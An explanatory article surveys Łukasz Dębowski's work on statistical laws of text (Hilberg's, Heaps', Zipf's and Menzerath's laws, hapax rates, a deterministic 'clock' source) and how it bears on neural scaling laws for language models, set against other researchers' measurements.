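Some psycholinguists hold that speakers spread information evenly, so that the entropy of each word given all the earlier words stays constant through a text. In *Constant conditional entropy and related hypotheses* (2013), Ferrer-i-Cancho, Dębowski and Moscoso del Prado Martín argued, without new data, that this contradicts Hilberg's law, which says that this entropy falls as the context grows. They also showed that if every word must have the same probability given its predecessors, and words can combine freely, then the words are independent and equally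 likely at each position. *The placement of the head that maximizes predictability* (2017) points out that scrambling a real text can produce one with constant entropy. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) later tested news texts and found that entropy fell sharply at the start of documents, then stayed flat or fell slightly. Constancy is therefore a fair approximation only for the later parts of a document.

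Menzerath's law holds that longer words have, on average, shorter syllables. In *Can Menzerath's law be a criterion of complexity in communication?* (2021), Iván Torre, Dębowski and Antoni Hernández-Fernández derived the relation for a memoryless random source and found that the source also follows the law. The basic law is therefore as poor a test of meaningful language as Zipf's law. They then examined Project Gutenberg texts in 21 languages and found that syllables became longer again in sufficiently long words. This reversal could serve as a test, because it does not happen in the random source.

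Dębowski and his former student Tomasz Steifer asked whether a code that compresses well also predicts well. Their paper, *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020), appeared in *The Bulletin of Symbolic Logic* in 2022. It concerns individual sequences that pass every computable test of randomness for their source. They proved that the probabilities behind a universal code also yield a universal predictor if the code never gives any symbol too small a probability, a condition that PPM easily meets.

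Wieczyński and Dębowski (2025), in *Long-Range Dependence in Word Time Series*, measured how quickly the dependence between words weakens with distance. They used word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. They then computed the correlation between the lists for words a given distance apart. The square of this correlation gives a lower bound on the information the two words share. In Project Gutenberg books, the correlation fell as a stretched exponential up to distances of about 1,000 words. This decay is slower than the exponential decay of a typical finite-state model, but the result covers only pairs of words within that range. They found no systematic sign of long-range dependence in a collection of texts written by language models.

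### Words that occur once

In recent solo work, Dębowski returns to vocabulary growth. A hapax is a word type that occurs exactly once in a text, and the hapax rate is the share of all types that are hapaxes. This rate determines how fast the vocabulary grows. If v(n) is the expected number of types in n tokens and the tokens are independent, the expected number of hapaxes is approximately n·v′(n). The hapax rate is then n·v′(n)/v(n), the slope of the vocabulary curve on logarithmic axes. If 40% of the types are hapaxes, 1% more text brings about 0.4% more types. If Heaps' law held exactly, the hapax rate would equal its exponent β at every text length.

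In novel-length English texts, the hapax rate (the share of distinct words that occur only once) falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of text length. In *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2025), Dębowski compared several simple formulas for this fall and derived a corrected version of both laws from each. A logistic (S-shaped) curve worked well. Each formula also determines how many distinct words occur twice, three times and so on, and Dębowski could not prove that the logistic formula never makes any of these numbers negative.

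One logistic curve is easy to check by hand. If the hapax rate is 1/(1 + n/c), the number of types is cn/(c + n), which never exceeds c. With c at 10,000, a text of 10,000 tokens has 5,000 types, of which 2,500 occur once, 1,250 twice and 625 three times. For logistic curves that fall more or less steeply, it is harder to determine whether any of these counts can be negative. In August 2026 Dębowski proved in *Vocabulary Growth Fundamentals* that the counts in the logistic model are never negative. He showed that its vocabulary curve is a Bernstein function, a non-negative function whose successive derivatives alternate in sign. He disclosed that a dialogue with ChatGPT had inspired the paper and that he had used the chatbot to search for existing mathematics.

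The logistic model fits novels better than very large collections, where the hapax rate falls and then rises. Dębowski suggests that such collections mix a limited core vocabulary with a growing number of typing errors and other rare strings. These strings, which many linguists would not call words, may follow a power law for the same reason that random typing does.

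## From word statistics to neural scaling laws

The rate at which new words appear in a text is also related to how much a language model improves with more training text. Dębowski took up Hilberg's law in 2000, before anyone was asking how much models improve this way. Twenty years later, researchers measuring large models began to find similar power laws.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, here a word or part of a word. Its cross entropy on a test text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a cross entropy of three bits per token. On average, no model can get below the entropy rate h, because no model can predict better than the true probabilities.

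A neural scaling law is an observed pattern in which this loss falls as a power law as training data, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or computing power grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured exponents of about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Their formulas have no constant term, so the predicted loss approaches zero. For a stationary source, that would mean an entropy rate of zero, as Hilberg had supposed in 1990.

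### Two rediscoveries

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model of data that produces such curves. In his model, numbered items arrive independently with Zipf-distributed frequencies, each item has a fixed label, and a learner memorises the labels it has seen. Apart from the terminology, the data are a Santa Fe process with independent K's.

The learner fails only when an item appears for the first time. The chance of that is the slope of the vocabulary curve, which falls as n^(β−1) under Heaps' law, so the error follows a power law with a scaling exponent of 1 − β. In the earlier example with β at one half, about 0.7% of tokens refer to a new fact after 10,000 tokens, and 0.07% after a million.

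Hutter noted that the error of a learner with a fixed, finite number of unknowns typically falls as 1/n or 1/√n. Smaller exponents therefore suggest data of unbounded complexity, which is close to Dębowski's objection to finite-state models. But the memorising learner also follows a power law, with exponent 1, when item frequencies fall exponentially. So a small exponent is informative, but a power-law learning curve alone is not evidence of Zipf's law in the data.

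In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) interpreted a similar model more broadly. They supposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those it needs most often. If the k-th quantum is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the excess loss falls as N^(−α) with the number of parameters N and as D^(−α/(α+1)) with the amount of data D.

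Their evidence from real language models is thin. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change a small model's parameters, a rough guide to which tokens rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and they estimated the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more. In his 2023 slides, Dębowski listed both works as independent reinventions of the Santa Fe process.

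### The clock model

His own answer to the scaling laws was a preprint of February 2023 with the same title as the slides. Dębowski wanted a source for which the loss really does go to zero. A Santa Fe process with independent K's cannot do this, because the choice of the next fact stays unpredictable for ever. He replaced that random narration with a fixed list of numbers, which he called multiperiodic:

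1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 5, 1, 6, ...

In one infinite sequence of numbers, 1 fills every second place. Once the 1s are deleted, 2 fills every third place of what remains. Once the 2s are deleted as well, 3 fills every fourth place, and so on. Dębowski pictured this as a clock with infinitely many hands, each of which moves only when none of the hands before it moves. The sequence is deterministic, yet its frequencies are Zipfian, with 1 making up half of the tokens, 2 a sixth, 3 a twelfth, and r a share of 1/(r(r+1)).

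In general, the period of the number r can be about c·r for any positive constant c. The share of tokens whose number is at least r then falls as r^(−1/c), and T tokens contain about T^(c/(c+1)) different facts.

The learner in the slides is given the order of the facts in advance, but not their values. It reads T tokens, stores up to N values and guesses the rest, so it is wrong on half of the tokens whose facts it has not stored. With the sequence above and plenty of data, a learner that can store 99 facts is wrong on 0.5% of tokens, and one that can store 999 is wrong on 0.05%. For general c, the error falls as N^(−1/c) when memory is the limit and as T^(−1/(c+1)) when data is. The preprint derives the same exponents for cross entropy.

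The data exponent is therefore always the smaller of the two, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found it to be the larger. If c is about 13, which reproduces their parameter exponent of 0.076, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.071. Dębowski conceded that this mismatch was "an important drawback". He also warned that an overly simple model of data makes overly simple learners look good. For a stationary source and unlimited data, counting strings is enough to make the best possible predictions. Cleverer methods have an advantage only when data or parameters are limited, as they are for every real model.

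The current version of the preprint has a new title and a narrower aim. It presents the clock sequences, with the hands started at random positions, as an ergodic source with zero entropy rate that obeys both Zipf's and Hilberg's laws. Earlier sources that obeyed Hilberg's law had a positive entropy rate, were non-ergodic or needed a more complicated construction. The new source is not mixing, and finding an equally elementary mixing source remains an open problem.

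### From Zipf's law to a limit on learning

Dębowski returned to scaling, without the clock, in the preprint *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025, revised 2026). He derived Heaps' law from Zipf's, Hilberg's law from Heaps', and a form of neural scaling from Hilberg's. Throughout, he worked with rates, such as the number of new types per token after a reader has seen t tokens.

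Suppose that words follow Zipf's law, with the frequency of the k-th most common word staying between two fixed multiples of k^(−1/β). If tokens are independent, new types appear at a rate of about t^(−(1−β)) per token after t tokens, which gives Heaps' law. But real words come in bursts, so a word that has just occurred is more likely than usual to occur again. The rest of the argument needs only a lower bound on the rate of new types, which Dębowski obtains while allowing limited bursts. Given one occurrence of a word of frequency p, the chance of finding it again at any particular distance must be at most a fixed multiple of p^δ, where δ is at most 1.

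The value of δ is 1 for independent words, but he thinks language may need a smaller value. A smaller δ weakens the result, because the guaranteed rate of new types is t^(−(1−β)/δ). With β at 0.8, the rate falls as t^(−0.2) if δ is 1 but as t^(−0.4) if δ is one half.

**Heaps to Hilberg.** Dębowski assumes that the text splits into narration and knowledge, as in a Santa Fe process, and that the two are independent. The narration must be stationary and ergodic, and a single token must have finite entropy. Each fact must also have at least a fixed amount of uncertainty given all the facts before it on the list. Every new type then adds at least that much information, so the unpredictability of the next stretch of text exceeds h by at least a fixed multiple of the rate of new types.

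The last theorem applies to any source whose excess unpredictability falls no faster than t^(−(1−β)). A model trained on t tokens has only the information in those tokens, so its excess loss can fall no faster either.

A model's parameters can store only a limited number of bits, which sets a minimum loss. Take β as one half and, for simplicity, let s tokens contain √s bits of information beyond the term hs. A test text of 40,000 tokens then contains 200 such bits. A model that can store 100 bits lacks at least 100 of them, which adds at least 0.0025 bits per token to its loss. For a model that can store 200 bits, the same calculation on 160,000 tokens gives a minimum of 0.00125. In general, this minimum falls as a power of the model's storage capacity, with exponent (1−β)/β.

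Dębowski thus arrived at two inequalities: the data exponent is at most 1 − β, and the parameter exponent is at most (1−β)/β. The theorem gives a lower bound on the loss, so it limits how fast the loss can fall but does not show that a trained network reaches that rate. Even a network that learns nothing satisfies it. The abstract's description of neural scaling as "a consequence of Zipf's law" is too strong, because a full derivation would also need a proof that training finds and stores the available information fast enough. Later in the preprint, he uses the more accurate phrase "structural constraint on learning curves".

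The theorem also includes a term for compute, which Dębowski considers its more fragile part. He measures compute by how unpredictable the finished model is to somebody who has the training data. By this measure, a deterministic training program uses zero compute, however long it runs. He suggests that a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity would work better, but would make the proof much harder. The theory still lacks a scaling law for compute.

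Dębowski calls the Santa Fe decomposition "highly idealized" and would like to replace it with a condition such as strong non-ergodicity. He also offers a more modest interpretation, in which the "facts" are the spellings of words. A reader cannot guess the spelling of an unfamiliar word but knows it after seeing it once. If spellings are arbitrary enough, Zipf's law for words could produce Hilberg's law even if texts conveyed no knowledge of the world. Both interpretations can be right, and the theorem provides no way to distinguish between them.

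### Comparison with measured exponents

Compressed corpora give an estimate of about 0.8 for β, which puts the upper limits on the exponents at 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. The figures from 2020, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, are below these limits and so are consistent with the general inequalities. They contradict the exact toy model with independent K's, which predicts exponents equal to the limits.

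Dębowski pointed to a difference in scale, with billions of tokens behind his β and trillions behind the results of Kaplan and colleagues. But their corpus had about 23 billion tokens, or 96 gigabytes of text. The largest corpus behind his β had 7.8 billion characters, so theirs was roughly twelve times larger, not a thousand times. In one passage of the preprint, he correctly treats Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent as the larger of their two exponents, but in another he reverses them and worries that the result contradicts his theorem. Neither order would contradict it, because the theorem sets a separate ceiling for each exponent.

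Newer measurements cause more trouble. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, showed that leaving out the constant term, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, can make an exponent come out at less than half its proper size. Dębowski's theory concerns the loss above h, so exponents fitted without a constant are a poor test of it. With a constant included, they refitted the published training runs behind Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and trained small transformers of their own. (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models.)

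| | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limits for β = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2020 measurements, no constant | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted with a constant | 0.347 | 0.367 |
| Two-layer transformers, with a constant | 0.354 | 0.511 |

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives a similar data exponent for the Chinchilla runs, 0.34, from a formula that treats the network's width and depth separately. All of these values are above the limits. If the refitted Chinchilla exponents describe the approach to the true entropy rate, β is at most about 0.63.

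The exponents may not describe how the loss approaches h. If the fitted constant is higher than h, the remaining loss seems to fall more steeply than it does. This matters most for the two-layer transformers, whose data exponents describe the approach to the lowest loss each model size can reach, which is high for a small model with a context of 100 tokens. The value of β is just as doubtful, because it comes from a compressor that learns more slowly than a neural network. The newer figures rule out the combination of β at 0.8 with these exponents taken at face value.

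It is also unsettled which exponent is larger. In the toy model, the data exponent divided by the parameter exponent equals β, so the ratio should be about 0.8 and cannot exceed 1. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published results in which this ratio ranges from 0.82 to 2.70 for web text. Dębowski suspects that parameter counts are part of the problem, because networks may store different amounts of information per parameter.

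### Other routes to scaling laws

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, also start from Hilberg's law but predict a value for the data exponent. They further assume that the correlation between two tokens falls as a power of the distance between them. In a finite corpus, random noise hides the weakest correlations, so a model can learn to use context only up to a certain distance. More data lowers the noise and extends that distance. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, its loss is the entropy of the next token given a context of that length.

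The predicted exponent is the exponent of entropy decay divided by twice the exponent of correlation decay. For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, the measured exponents are 0.325 and 0.88, which give a prediction of 0.185. With a hundred times as much data, the usable context grows about fourteenfold and the excess loss falls to 43% of its former value. For Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141. Both predictions agree well with the learning curves of transformers trained on these texts, though only over contexts of a few tens of tokens.

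Their entropy exponents correspond to a β of about 0.68 for the stories and 0.74 for Wikipedia, lower than the 0.8 from compression. The learning-curve exponents satisfy Dębowski's inequality on both datasets, since 0.185 is well below 0.325 for the stories and 0.141 is well below 0.265 for Wikipedia.

Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning to the distance between related tokens, while Dębowski attributes it to the rarity of facts. In a single long text from a Santa Fe process with independent K's, the tokens have no correlation at any distance, so the formula based on correlations cannot be applied. A learner still improves as a power law because it keeps encountering rare facts. Cagnetta and colleagues called Dębowski's construction "highly stylized" and doubted how well it captures long-range dependence in language. Dębowski replied that his derivation does not need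 their assumption about correlations.

Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues pose a more basic challenge, because their data contained no power laws. They generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, with 50,000 links placed at random, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. No point was much more common than the others, and each step depended only on the current position. The loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Zipf's law is therefore not necessary for neural scaling. Dębowski's theorem does not imply otherwise, but the result weakens any inference from a scaling law back to the statistics of language.

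They also trained transformers on text from a bigram model, which picks each token by looking only at the one before. With about 50,000 possible tokens, the past of such a text shares at most 16 bits of information with its future. The data exponent was still 0.55, close to the roughly 0.5 found for real English. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for the bigram text but about 0.5 for English under the same training method. A likely reason for the similar data exponents is that the bigram model has some 33 million word pairs of very unequal frequency. A learner therefore keeps meeting new pairs throughout the experiment, much as it would keep meeting new facts from Dębowski's endless list.

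*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives scaling from Zipf's law in such a setting. The model represents tokens with fixed random vectors, which limits its capacity. The paper calculates how the excess loss depends on model width, vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the resulting curves closely match experiments on two collections of English text. Zipf's law can thus lead to neural scaling through limited capacity alone, without long memory in the source.

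### Remarks on language models

Dębowski told a seminar in May 2023, "Large language models surprised me, too!" He illustrated the point with two poems about language models that he had asked ChatGPT to write, one optimistic and one catastrophic. In the 2025 preprint, he called large models a game-changer for research on language and cognition because they let researchers test probabilistic hypotheses about language in far more detail than before.

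He also wondered whether the clock could become a practical alternative to them. One could reset its hands at random or make them depend on each other, so that the sequence of topics came closer to the rhythm of daily chores or human speech. Learning the movements of the hands from real text is the open problem. He asked in the seminar whether this might be a more transparent approach to artificial intelligence than transformers, and answered in the preprint of that year, "We do not know but maybe this approach is worth investigating."

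Dębowski disclosed that he had drafted several paragraphs of the introduction and conclusion of his 2025 preprint in a dialogue with ChatGPT and then edited them critically. He also submitted the article to an automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and followed some of its suggestions.
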